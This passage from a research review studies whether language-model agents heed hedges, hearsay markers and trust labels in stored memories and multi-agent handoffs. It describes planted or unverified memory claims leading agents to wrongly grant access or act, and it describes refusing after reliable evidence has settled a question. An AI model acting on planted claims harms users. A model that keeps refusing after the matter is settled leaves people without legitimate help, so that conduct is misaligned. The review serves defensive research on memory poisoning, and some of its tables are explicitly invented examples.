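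Zhan and colleagues also tested how stored memories affect actions. They gave seven models a memory and a request that depended on it. The user had supplied the information in half the cases, and the model should act only in those. The table gives the average results.

| What the model saw | Acted when it should not | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
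| Claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim without its source, plus a trust label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source, plus a trust label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models acted equally often in both cases because they had no way to tell the cases apart. Wording such as "a third-party report says" helped only a little, which fits Kwon's finding that models often discount hearsay only weakly. The general warning that memory might be unreliable reduced right and wrong actions alike. Only the labels prevented most of the wrong actions without reducing the right ones.

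With a label but no source in the sentence, GPT-5.4 mini was again the exception, acting wrongly in 33.1% of cases, while the other six models did so in less than 2%. Like Motwani's results, this suggests that a developer has to test the particular model before relying on visible labels.

Kwon's "unverified" tag was much less reliable than these labels, probably because it was used differently. It was the same on true and false records, whereas Zhan and colleagues labeled the user's statements differently from other people's. Their prompt also explained what each label permitted. For example, "unendorsed" information could not settle a detail of an important action without confirmation. Kwon's tag gave a reason for doubt but no guidance on what to do about it. None of these experiments varied only the explanation, so how much it contributed is unknown.

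Zhan and colleagues also showed that software can assign the labels. A model identified the message that each stored claim came from, and a fixed rule converted the speaker's role into a label. In a test that ran from conversation to action, this cut wrong actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while correct actions went from 139 to 140. The system still failed to complete 60% of legitimate requests, partly because it had never stored the necessary information.

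Both sets of labels indicate who supplied a claim, not how sure that person was. If the user says "I think the invoice goes to Dana, but check first", the statement counts as trusted in Motwani's scheme and authorised in Zhan and colleagues'. A memory therefore needs to keep the hedge as well as the label, because how trustworthy people are doesn't determine how certain they sound.

### The price of caution

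Motwani also measured how the protection affects ordinary use, when nobody is planting anything. Under the enforced rules, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89 to 100% with no protection. All six models have the same figure because of the workload's design. Fifteen of the 105 relevant requests depended on a legitimate detail that had first arrived in a document, and each of these required one exchange with the user. Once the user confirmed the detail, the system stored it as trusted and did not ask again, so the number of these exchanges depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how often it uses them.

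When labels were not enforced, the careful models involved the user more often. Sonnet and Haiku each completed 75% of requests without involving the user, and Gemini completed 70%. Many of their exchanges with the user were about something the user had already told them. These made up about 52% of Gemini's exchanges and about 42% of both Sonnet's and Haiku's.

The repeated questions came from memory consolidation. Suppose the agent's memory holds a supplier's new account number from an e-mail, marked as untrusted. The agent asks the user, who confirms the number. The memory system then merges the user's answer with the e-mail entry and, to be safe, gives the combined entry the lower of the two trust levels. The next time the agent needs the number, it sees an untrusted entry and asks again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted entries.

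The same problem was more extreme when Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest trust level of any source in the conversation. Wrong actions fell to 5.1%, but so did right ones. Cerruti and colleagues deleted any permission record that cited a source without the authority to grant it. This cut wrong actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague who had only mentioned them. Trust has to be assigned to individual claims and sources, because a rule that distrusts everything associated with one weak source will discard sound information.

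### Doubt that the next agent never receives

Many systems divide a job among several agents. One might choose a search query, another read the results and a third write the answer. Each usually passes on its decision without indicating how close the decision was.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, illustrate the problem with an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it always passes on the most probable query, the next agent receives the same words both times. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the two sets of probabilities and $\Phi$ the rule that picks a query. Then

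$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$$

for any method $g$ of estimating confidence from the query alone. The next agent may notice that a query is badly worded, but it can't discover from the query that the choice was nearly a tie.

This doubt starts as the first agent's own confidence, not as a marker in its input, and it reaches the second agent only if the first one writes it down. If the first agent writes "I chose this query, but two others were almost as good", it then depends on the next agent to use and preserve that remark, just as a human speaker does.

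The argument from the three queries is a matter of logic. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* also argues, more debatably, that agents should pass on part of their internal state because numbers and words lose too much. Shi and colleagues support this with a small experiment. A model with about 1.5 billion parameters searched the web and answered each question 20 times, and they counted it as uncertain about a question if its answers varied widely. They tested how well a predictor could detect that uncertainty from different kinds of handoff. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random stable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

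| What the predictor received | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.62 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.67 |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.79 |
| The answer and the model's internal state | 0.87 |

The internal state was the most informative, but the verbal description recovered much of the difference and is far easier to use. Passing on internal states requires access to the first model's workings and a second model that can interpret them, which rules out many commercial systems. The experiment measured only whether a predictor could detect uncertainty, not whether an agent given the same information would make better decisions.

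Arithmetic is a simple case in which doubt disappears at a handoff. In one of Kwon's tests, a model received an incorrect subtotal with a note that nobody had verified it, then used the figure in five later totals. The note made no difference, and all five contained the error. The calculation itself was sound, since adding $200 to an unverified $5,000 gives $5,200. But the new total is just as unverified as the old one, and a later agent that receives only "$5,200" has no reason to check it.

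### Errors passing down a pipeline

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how errors become harder to spot as agents rework them. The pipeline had a researcher that extracted figures from company filings, an analyst that calculated changes and ratios, a writer and a reviewer. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, with no confidence levels or sources. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's output and asked GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to look for suspicious claims at each stage.

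GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher agent's output, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% after the reviewer. In the paper's illustration, a wrong cost figure becomes a percentage rise, which the writer then attributes to supply-chain disruption. A reader would have to reconstruct the original figure to check that explanation. Repeated paraphrasing also strengthened hedged X-ray findings, but in this experiment each agent turned the claim into a different kind of statement. The experiment shows how later agents lose the means to question a claim, but it tracked wrong numbers rather than hedges, so it did not measure how often stated doubt is lost.

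Singh and Pawar then added software that compared the numbers with reference data. With a check after every handoff, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 60.7% with none. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the early checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors, with no later agent to fix them. The comparison therefore shows the value of correcting errors before other agents build on them, but doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

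The paper also includes a mathematical model, which is more speculative than these measurements. It treats each handoff as a separate chance to catch an error and multiplies the shares that escaped the three checks:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

The predicted survival rate of 10.6% is well below the measured 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted. The multiplication is also doubtful because it assumes that each check catches its usual share of the errors that earlier checks missed. If so, the three checks together would have caught 89.4% of the errors. They caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the first check caught alone, so the later checks missed most of the errors that the first had missed. The paper's prediction that 8 to 12% of errors would survive in a six-agent pipeline relies on the same assumption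 and is probably too low.

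## Why do models read a marker and still not act on it?

A model may act as if a marker were absent, or leave the marker out of a rewrite. These failures may have different causes. The table lists seven possible explanations and what we would expect to see if each were right. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text.

| Explanation | Failure | Expected observation |
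|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't take the marker in | Decisions | The marker changes neither its reasoning nor its probabilities |
| The model takes the marker in but needs little evidence to act | Decisions | The marker lowers its probabilities, and higher stakes make it more careful |
| The marker disappears before a model rewrites the text | Rewrites | The stored form no longer separates hedged claims from flat ones |
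| The model's own belief replaces the writer's doubt | Rewrites | Claims the model believes become surer, and claims it doubts become less sure |
| The model picks words partly at random | Rewrites | Always picking the most probable word reduces the changes |
| Pretraining teaches habits of writing | Both | The behaviour varies with genre and exists before post-training |
| Post-training rewards confident answers | Both | The behaviour appears or grows during post-training |

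### What agents write before they act

Kwon used agents' written reasons to separate the first two explanations. Given the note "Alice is reportedly an admin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the doubt in 18 of the 19 requests it granted, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never did. One reason from these two models began "Since Alice is reportedly an admin, her clearance matches", which repeats "reportedly" without treating it as a sign of doubt. None of the three models granted a request when the note stated that nobody had verified her clearance, so they could respond to a more explicit marker. Kwon concludes that GPT-4o mini and Llama never processed "reportedly" as a hedge, while Sonnet noticed the problem but had a low threshold for acting.

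The keyword search behind these counts may have miscounted Sonnet's remarks. Sonnet objected that the clearance came from memory and not from a verified source, which would be just as true of a flat note. Counting such remarks after flat notes would show whether "reportedly" prompted them. The other models may also have been influenced by the word without mentioning it. In Kwon's larger test, it had some effect on Llama, which granted access somewhat less often after "reportedly" than after a flat claim.

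A model's written reasons are imperfect evidence of why it chose an answer, because it can write a justification that had no part in the choice. Sometimes the written reasoning does affect the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models that counted coin tosses in writing gave answers that followed the written count even when it was wrong. A transcript alone doesn't show whether the reasoning in it affected the answer.

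Jhang found that "someone said" moved models' stated probabilities less than "you learned" did in 13 of 15 tests, so most of those models registered that the claim was hearsay. But the difference was small, so it would rarely change a decision.

Presenting evidence as hearsay reduced its average effect on models' confidence. In the seven tests for which Jhang reports the direction of change, hearsay also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, for example by becoming less sure after supporting evidence. Giving hearsay less weight would make these changes smaller but wouldn't reverse them. The smaller average effect may therefore partly reflect confusion about what the sentence implies.

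In Motwani's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used untrusted notes for drafts but not for actions, which gives some support to the idea of a threshold. But Sonnet 5.5 is a newer model and the notes had an explicit trust label, so the test doesn't show how Sonnet 4.6 interpreted "reportedly".

### Noticing a problem and using the source anyway

Models also set aside doubts they have raised themselves. In one scenario of *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models had to estimate customer retention from four workplace messages, one of which gave an impossibly narrow margin of error. All six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed that message alone. When they saw it with the other three, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in 12 to 29% of cases, and in 48 to 77% of those they endorsed the source anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Something seems off" about the message's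 claim of 49%, then gave it significant weight and estimated 52 to 55%, although the other sources pointed to about 82%.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured separately how well models judge a source and how well they apply that judgement. They had models rate each news outlet's reliability before deciding how far to move their own answer towards the outlet's figure. The ratings correlated with professional ones at 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The size of the models' updates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, which the researchers take as a substantial failure to apply them. That probably overstates the failure, because a reliable outlet whose figure is close to the model's first answer leaves little room for an update. Even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would therefore score below 1.

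A suggestion can also influence a model just by being in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added suggestions from a professor, a friend or a dog to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They tested three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters and sampled each question hundreds of times. On average, the suggestion multiplied the odds of the named answer by a roughly constant factor, whether the model initially gave that answer a high or low probability. A friend had about as much influence as a dog, and one model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A professor had more influence than a friend.

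A constant factor is what Bayes' rule gives for evidence of fixed strength, but the factor should depend on the source's accuracy. If a source picks the right answer out of four with probability $r$, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}.$$

At 25% accuracy the ratio is 1, so the suggestion should have no effect. At 0% the ratio is zero, which rules out the suggested answer. Yet the two models that Guo and colleagues tested this way became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer at both levels. Warnings not to trust the source weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The models did become less likely to choose B when told "the answer is not (B)", but they didn't infer such a denial from the source's 0% accuracy.

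These models are small, and some larger ones do better. Ravikiran and Vohra found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely followed a source that was right 20% of the time. But the result offers a reason why a marker can have an effect and still fail to protect a model. The marker only reduces the influence of a claim that the model would have done better without.

### Holding an answer without its evidence

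A hedge tells the reader how easily new evidence should overturn a claim. Li and colleagues studied whether models keep track of this by giving nine open models evidence about a coin. Some prompts listed 64 tosses, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. The researchers then added new tosses and measured how much the model's estimate depended on the old and new evidence. From these they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth:

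$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

The number of new tosses that the old ones are worth to a reader is $ma/S$, where $m$ is the number of new tosses, $a$ is how strongly the final estimate follows the old proportion of heads, and $S$ is how strongly it follows the new one. For an ideal reader, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones, whether they are presented as a list or a summary. For the models, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the figure was 58 to 67 in both formats.

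The weight models gave a report also depended on the question they were asked. When a source reported the coin's probability of heads, no new evidence moved the answer to one question, while for an equivalent question the report counted as much as 54 tosses. Li and colleagues conclude that models hold an answer but not how much evidence supports it, and work that out again from the text whenever they need it. If the same applies to hedges, that would help explain why "probably", "unverified" and "reportedly" have such different effects in different prompts. Nobody has yet repeated the coin experiment with hedged claims.

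### Looking for doubt inside the model

To look for a marker in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of the text from those numbers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, probes on two models scored 0.87 and 0.88 at separating impossible statistics from valid ones when the model saw a single claim, where guessing gives 0.5. When the model saw four sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The activations therefore seem to have lacked the doubt, rather than contained it without the model acting on it, although the probes could have missed a more complex signal. Explicit markers such as "unverified" may be more likely to remain in the activations, since reading them takes no statistical knowledge.

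Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, found the opposite pattern in 22 models reading medical claims. Probes could partly predict how strong the evidence for each claim was, scoring about 72 where guessing gives 50. But when the models were asked to grade the evidence, their answers had almost no correlation with the correct grades. The models seem to hold information about the evidence that they don't express.

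There are several reasons to doubt that interpretation. The probes learned from 14,425 graded claims, whereas the models saw at most eight examples. About 96% of the grades came from single trials ranked against others in the same collection, and a model couldn't determine where the boundaries between grades lay. The probes were also only about 47% accurate at choosing among four grades, below the 49% that always answering "low" would have scored. Tayebi Arasteh found that the signal came largely from the words in the claims and didn't carry over to other topics or grading systems. A probe that detects "may" shows that the word affected the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it to judge the claim.

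Related work makes it plausible that models represent both certainty and credibility, but it doesn't explain why an agent would read "reportedly" and still grant access. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats the uncertainty a model expresses in its own answers as a single direction in its activations. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) instead splits assertiveness into separate parts. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of eight news outlets, and that these expectations affect their output.

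### Why rewriting removes hedges

The memory system's search step is one possible cause, but Kwon's classifier showed that the embeddings preserve hedges, even in sentences about people whose names it had not seen in training. This is weaker evidence against the search step than it seems, because the search uses embeddings only to choose a record and then returns the record's text. A poor embedding could prevent the search from finding a record, but it couldn't remove "probably" from the text.

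The rewriting step is a more likely cause. The model that writes the memory receives the original words, but when Kwon ran mem0 with four models, each stored at least four of five test remarks without any uncertainty marker. Most of those remarks expressed little doubt in the first place. But telling the rewriting model to keep hedges made later agents much less likely to act on rumours, so that model can read the markers it otherwise drops.

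Belem and colleagues tested whether models overstate the certainty of claims they already believe. They measured how strongly each model supported or opposed each research finding, and compared this with how the model's rewrite changed the finding's certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, but it would have been clearly positive if belief drove the inflation. A model's stated belief is a rough measure, and the test covered only research findings. Still, models also inflated hedged X-ray findings about patients on whom they had no prior information. Belief matters more in question answering, where models are less likely to adopt a document's answer when they are confident in their own.

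Random word choice doesn't explain the inflation either. Distortion rose when Belem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, and most of the additional changes made claims more certain. So the more certain wording is often the model's most likely output. In Kwon's access tests, the overall gap between unhedged and hedged notes remained when sampling included some randomness, although Sonnet's rate of wrongly granting access after "probably" rose from 0% to 27%.

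### Habits from training

Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn how each genre usually sounds and write that way regardless of the source. This fits the greater distortion in news rewriting but fits the X-ray results less well, because radiologists have established ways of expressing doubt and a model that had learned them should keep the hedges. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also hints that familiarity with a phrase matters. Adding "possibly" to statements reduced models' overconfidence more reliably than adding "I'm 0% confident", and the paper suggests that the second phrase is rarer in training text.

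The argument that post-training causes models not to act on uncertainty markers began with research on the models' own answers. According to Belem and colleagues' summary, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that a preference for confident phrasing emerged after training on human preferences. Both the preference data and the reward models that score answers during such training penalised expressions of uncertainty. A further reason, from a 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues that Jhang cites, is that marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting doubt.

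Later results complicate this account. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* found that post-training did not consistently make models respond to "possibly" and "certainly" as the words' meanings suggest. In two post-trained Gemma 3 models, "certainly" even reduced overconfidence. Liao and colleagues found that recent GPT models add doubt when they revise papers for reviewers, so newer models don't favour confidence in every task.

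Guo and colleagues showed how post-training could affect a model's use of the markers it reads, as well as its own phrasing. Suppose training gives a reward $R$ whenever the model chooses the suggested answer, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from its earlier behaviour. The optimal solution adds $R/\beta$ to the log-odds of that answer. If the reward doesn't depend on who made the suggestion, a worthless source gains as much influence as a good one.

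They tried this on a small model with 800 artificial questions and two sources, one informative and one not. After training, the model followed both, though it still followed the informative source more. The final effect of a suggestion was

$$\Delta = A + B - C,$$

where $A$ is its effect before training, $B$ is the change that training makes to the answer's log-odds when the suggestion is present, and $C$ is the change when it is absent. The last term matters because training also altered the answers to questions without suggestions. Guo and colleagues lacked the intermediate versions of the real models, so they couldn't check whether commercial post-training has the same effect. Belem and colleagues tested only models that had already been through post-training, so their results can't separate its influence from that of pretraining either.

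### Which explanations have the most support?

For decisions, the best-supported explanation is that models take in many markers but give them too little weight to change what they do. Both stated probabilities and written reasons support this. Some models may still fail to take in particular words at all, and the clearest candidate is GPT-4o mini with "reportedly". It is still unclear whether the low weight comes from a low threshold for acting or from a poor sense of how strong the evidence is.

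When models rewrite hedged text, the evidence indicates that the hedges are lost in the rewriting step, and it counts against random word choice as the cause. The evidence against the model's own belief as the cause is weaker because it rests on one correlation. The leading hypotheses for why models prefer more confident wording are writing habits and post-training, and they could both be right. Post-training has somewhat more support because researchers have compared models before and after it and shown a possible mechanism, but they studied question answering and artificial tasks, not the rewriting of hedged text.

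## How can one test whether a model uses the markers it is given?

Comparing a model's answers with and without a marker shows whether the model uses it only if nothing else could have caused the difference. Other possible causes include the model's own knowledge, the order of the answer options, a habit of refusing and the presence of extra words. The researcher also has to decide beforehand what counts as a correct answer, because a model can follow the evidence without following the text.

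### Questions and passages

Suppose the researcher writes 300 questions with short factual answers, 100 about invented things and 200 about real ones.

A test can ask about something invented, such as "When did the footbridge in Selmouth open?" There is no such village, so the model has only the passage to go on, and its answer shows how it treats the marker without other information. In their study of sources, Schuster and colleagues dropped invented names and values that turned out to have a Wikipedia article. One of them also read all the altered facts and removed implausible ones, such as a married child.

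For the real questions, the researcher first measures the model's own confidence by sampling ten answers to each question without a passage. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) used an older method, which was to ask the model in two ways whether it was certain and sort the questions into four levels by its replies. The study then gave the model documents in which "Tom" replaced every correct answer. A model might reject "Tom" as the answer to a question about a date however the document was worded, so it is better to use a false answer that could be true, such as 1942 for the Sydney Harbour Bridge.

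Each passage then comes in seven versions that differ only in how they present the claim.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat | The footbridge opened in 1962. |
| Weak hedge | The footbridge probably opened in 1962. |
| Strong hedge | The footbridge might have opened in 1962. |
| Hearsay marker | Rumour has it that the footbridge opened in 1962. |
| Verification tag | The footbridge opened in 1962 (never checked). |
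| Doubt without a keyword | I only caught the end of the mayor's speech, but it sounded like 1962. |
| Neutral filler | The footbridge, which crosses a stream, opened in 1962. |

The version with half-heard speech contains none of the usual words of doubt. A model that discounts a claim containing "might" but accepts the half-heard speech may be reacting to particular words rather than to the quality of the evidence. The test also needs several wordings for each type of marker, because models can treat two phrases of the same type quite differently.

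In every version, the claim is true in half the passages and false in the other half. If all the hedged claims were false, a model that rejected anything hedged would get a perfect score. For the invented questions, the researcher can toss a coin to decide which of two years is correct. The model has no access to the result, so it should accept true and false claims equally often. If it doesn't, something in the items reveals which claims are true.

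With 300 questions, seven versions and two truth values, the test needs 4,200 prompts, plus the questions without a passage. Each prompt offers two years and "can't tell" as options. The researcher varies the order of the options between questions by rotating them, but keeps it the same across all versions of one question. Schuster and colleagues found that models that more strongly favoured options for their position showed weaker preferences between sources, so a fixed order could hide a marker's effect as well as imitate one.

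If the test uses two passages at once, it also has to present them in both orders. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested models on medical questions under five conditions: no document, a correct one, an incorrect one, and both in each order.

### A worked example with invented results

The numbers in this example are invented. The model first answers each of the 200 real questions ten times without a passage. It gets 100 of them right in only six or seven attempts (low confidence) and the other 100 right every time (high confidence). It then reads passages that give a false answer. The table shows how many times out of 100 it adopts that answer.

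| Own confidence before reading | Flat | "Might" | Neutral filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 50 | 79 |
| High | 40 | 30 | 41 |

The effect of the marker is the average drop from the flat column to the "might" column:

$$\frac{(80-50)+(40-30)}{2} = 20 \text{ points}.$$

The effect of the model's own confidence is the difference between the rows, averaged over the same two columns:

$$\frac{80+50}{2} - \frac{40+30}{2} = 30 \text{ points}.$$

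The interaction measures how much the marker's effect depends on confidence. It is the drop in the low row minus the drop in the high row, $30 - 10 = 20$ points.

So this model uses the marker, and its own confidence also matters. If only its confidence mattered, each row would have the same number under "flat" and "might". It is reasonable for the two to interact, since a hedge has little room to change an answer when the model is nearly certain. With only easy questions, researchers would have found a drop of 10 points and might have concluded that hedges hardly affect the model's answers.

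These figures come from a limited number of questions, so each needs a confidence interval. The model answers every question in both versions, which makes it possible to score each question separately. Let $d$ be 1 if the model adopted the false answer only after the flat passage, −1 if it did so only after the hedged one, and 0 if the hedge made no difference. The standard error of the average is

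$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{d^2} - \bar{d}^{\,2}}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and a bar means an average. Suppose that in the low row 34 questions score 1 and four score −1. Then $\bar{d} = 0.30$, $\overline{d^2} = 0.38$ and $SE = 0.054$. In the high row, 14 questions score 1 and four score −1, so $\bar{d} = 0.10$ and $SE = 0.041$. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate:

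| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the marker, low confidence | 30 points | 19 to 41 |
| Effect of the marker, high confidence | 10 points | 2 to 18 |
| Average effect of the marker | 20 points | 13 to 27 |
| Interaction | 20 points | 7 to 33 |

The interval for the interaction is twice as wide as the interval for the average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely would take four times as many questions. This is a reason to doubt claims based on small tests that a model heeds hedges "only when it is unsure".

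Suppose the neutral filler changed 18 of the model's 200 answers, nine in each direction, so that the model adopted 120 false answers both with and without it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report this kind of result in *The Illusion of Robustness*, where irrelevant text changes individual answers but overall accuracy stays steady. The 18 changes give the researcher a measure of how easily this model changes its answer for no reason. After "might", 56 answers changed, 48 of them in the expected direction, far more than with the filler.

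Repeating the same prompts doesn't narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of questions. Kwon set the temperature to zero so that answers hardly varied, and gave no intervals, describing the resulting rates as exact facts about a set of constructed cases. That description is fair, but the rates don't show how the models would do with other cases. Testing many markers on many models can also produce false positives. Six markers and five models give 30 comparisons, and if no marker had any effect, one or two would still look significant at the usual 5% level. Schuster and colleagues corrected for this and reported only effects that were significant in at least ten of their 13 models.

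### True claims and a second source

A model that answered "can't tell" after every hedge would do well on the false passages, but on the true ones it would miss questions it could have answered. If a model gets 65% of the low-confidence questions right without a passage and 95% after an unhedged true claim, it should score between those figures after a hedged true claim. A score of 50% would mean that the model did worse with the hedged claim than with no passage, either because it became over-cautious or because the passage made the model's own answer harder to recall.

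Invented entities have no such baseline, and when a marked claim is the only evidence, nobody can say that a refusal was wrong. A second source solves this. Suppose two models use notes tagged "unverified" to decide whether to grant invented employees access, and in some prompts they can also see a staff register that is always right. The table shows how often each model grants access, again with invented figures.

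| Evidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Note alone, claim true | 10% | 10% |
| Note alone, claim false | 10% | 10% |
| Note and register, claim true | 95% | 30% |
| Note and register, claim false | 1% | 1% |

The models look equally careful when given only the note. The register shows that model B keeps refusing even after reliable evidence has settled the matter, so it treats "unverified" as a reason to stop rather than check. Without the third row, a researcher would have no reason to prefer model A.

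The task is easy if the register is always right. A harder version would include some cases where the register is out of date and marked as such. Another version replaces the register with a copy of the note from the same author. If the copy makes the model grant more often, the model is treating repetition as support.

The test should also include notes that wrongly lower an employee's clearance, to rule out a general bias towards granting requests.

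### Did the model notice the marker?

When a marker has no effect, the model may have missed it, or noticed it and made the same decision regardless. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model after the decision, in a separate copy of the conversation, "How sure was the writer of the passage?" Asking before the decision would draw attention to the marker and could change the result.

A test has to measure a model's decisions separately from what it says about uncertainty. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models that advised users on subjects such as health and finance over several turns, while documents, some of them misleading, accumulated in their input. The researchers recorded whether a model acknowledged the contradictions between documents and whether its final advice was dangerous. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions in 51% of cases and gave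 dangerous advice in 67%, while Mistral-7B acknowledged them in 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. Within each of the four smaller models, the final advice was dangerous about as often when the model had acknowledged a contradiction as when it hadn't.

The percentages are unreliable. The researchers detected acknowledgement by searching for keywords, and between 41 and 68% of the hits depended on the word "however", which may be unrelated to any contradiction. A 3-billion-parameter model classified which advice was dangerous, and it overestimated the danger about threefold. Its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But people who labelled a sample of the answers confirmed that acknowledging a conflict and giving safe advice were separate things. A test of markers should therefore report noticing and using as separate results, and score noticing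 with a direct question instead of a keyword search.

### Judging rewritten text

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but testing whether a summary preserves a marker requires judging how certain two texts sound. One approach is to score the certainty of each text separately and subtract one score from the other. Belem and colleagues tested two classifiers that work this way, both small language models that earlier researchers had trained on human ratings of certainty. For the test, they had two large models change only a few words in each of 400 research findings to make it sound more certain, less certain or equally certain.

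One of the classifiers detected the loss of certainty well. It scored how probable a finding sounded on a scale from −1 to 1, and the score typically fell by 1.93 when the edit made the finding less certain. When the edit made the finding more certain, the score typically didn't change, because most findings already scored near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. This saturation is a serious defect in a tool for studying certainty inflation, because it hides increases in certainty.

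Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two unlabelled texts directly, once in each order. If the two answers agreed on which text was more certain but not on how much, they used the answer that gave the smaller difference. If the answers contradicted each other, they counted the pair as a tie. Unlike the other classifier, this method correctly rated "the heart is a normal size" as more certain than "the cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size".

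To validate the judge, the researchers recruited 138 people online and kept 129 after removing those who failed an attention check, spent too long away from the screen or clicked through too fast. These people compared 240 pairs of texts. The researchers measured how well each person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. The judge scored 0.16 higher than the better classifier, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.25.

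That makes the judge a better stand-in for public opinion than one randomly chosen person, but it can still be wrong in a particular case. In one radiology sentence, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". In the rewrite, it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, although both sentences leave open whether there is fluid.

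### What low agreement between people implies

The annotators' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Belem and colleagues note that earlier studies of certainty found similar levels. With agreement this low, no single person's ratings can serve as the correct answers, so a judge needs to be checked against the average of many people. Low agreement also explains part of the judge's lead over individuals, because a person whose ratings are right on average but vary a lot will match the consensus poorly.

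Three of the researchers labelled 150 of the edited pairs themselves and disagreed most about pairs meant to be equally certain. Their agreement was only 0.22 on those pairs, compared with about 0.74 on pairs where the edit had raised or lowered certainty. This matters for any measure that counts every departure from "no difference" as a distortion.

If a judge mistakenly reports increases and decreases in certainty equally often, the direction of a model's bias is easier to establish than the total amount of distortion. Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 20 more certain and leaving the other 80 unchanged. The judge spots all 20, but mistakes eight of the unchanged sentences for more certain and another eight for less certain. It then reports 28 increases and eight decreases, a distortion rate of 36% when the true rate is 20%. The gap between increases and decreases is still 20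 points because the errors cancel out.

A researcher can check the judge by adding pairs whose certainty hasn't changed, including some with identical texts, and counting how often it wrongly reports an increase and how often a decrease. It also helps to report clear differences separately from slight ones.

### Asking the judge the right question

A model that judges one question well can fail at a similar one. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a study of tools for catching lost hedges and attributions in agents' memories, gave models a source and the memory written from it, and asked whether the memory would mislead a later reader. A human labeller had marked 20 of 44 real memories as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. The models' explanations suggest that they missed these because they tended to check whether the "core fact" had survived, which it usually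 had. On examples written to be difficult, with more blatant markers of doubt in the source, Haiku caught 24 of 26.

Belem and colleagues asked which text sounded surer, a question that directs attention to the wording rather than the fact. That may be why their judge did better, but nobody has compared the two questions on the same texts. Kwon's labels are also uncertain because Kwon, the paper's author, was the only labeller. When Kwon labelled 40 other memories a second time, the two sets of labels matched on 77% of the clear decisions.

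Searching for a fixed list of words is cheaper than using a judge, and the results are easy to check. Against expert labels, Kwon's lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Adding words to a list may not help it catch new phrasings. Kwon added forty terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings, which raised the share caught from 25% to 92%, but the enlarged list caught only 14% of a new set of similarly unusual phrasings. People can express doubt in countless ways, and phrases such as "my sense is" or "scuttlebutt" are easy to overlook. A small model did better than the list when Kwon gave it a single sentence and asked it only to say whether the sentence contained a hedge or an attribution, and to quote the words. On a balanced sample, the model found 79% of the hedges, compared with 62% for the list, with about as few false alarms.

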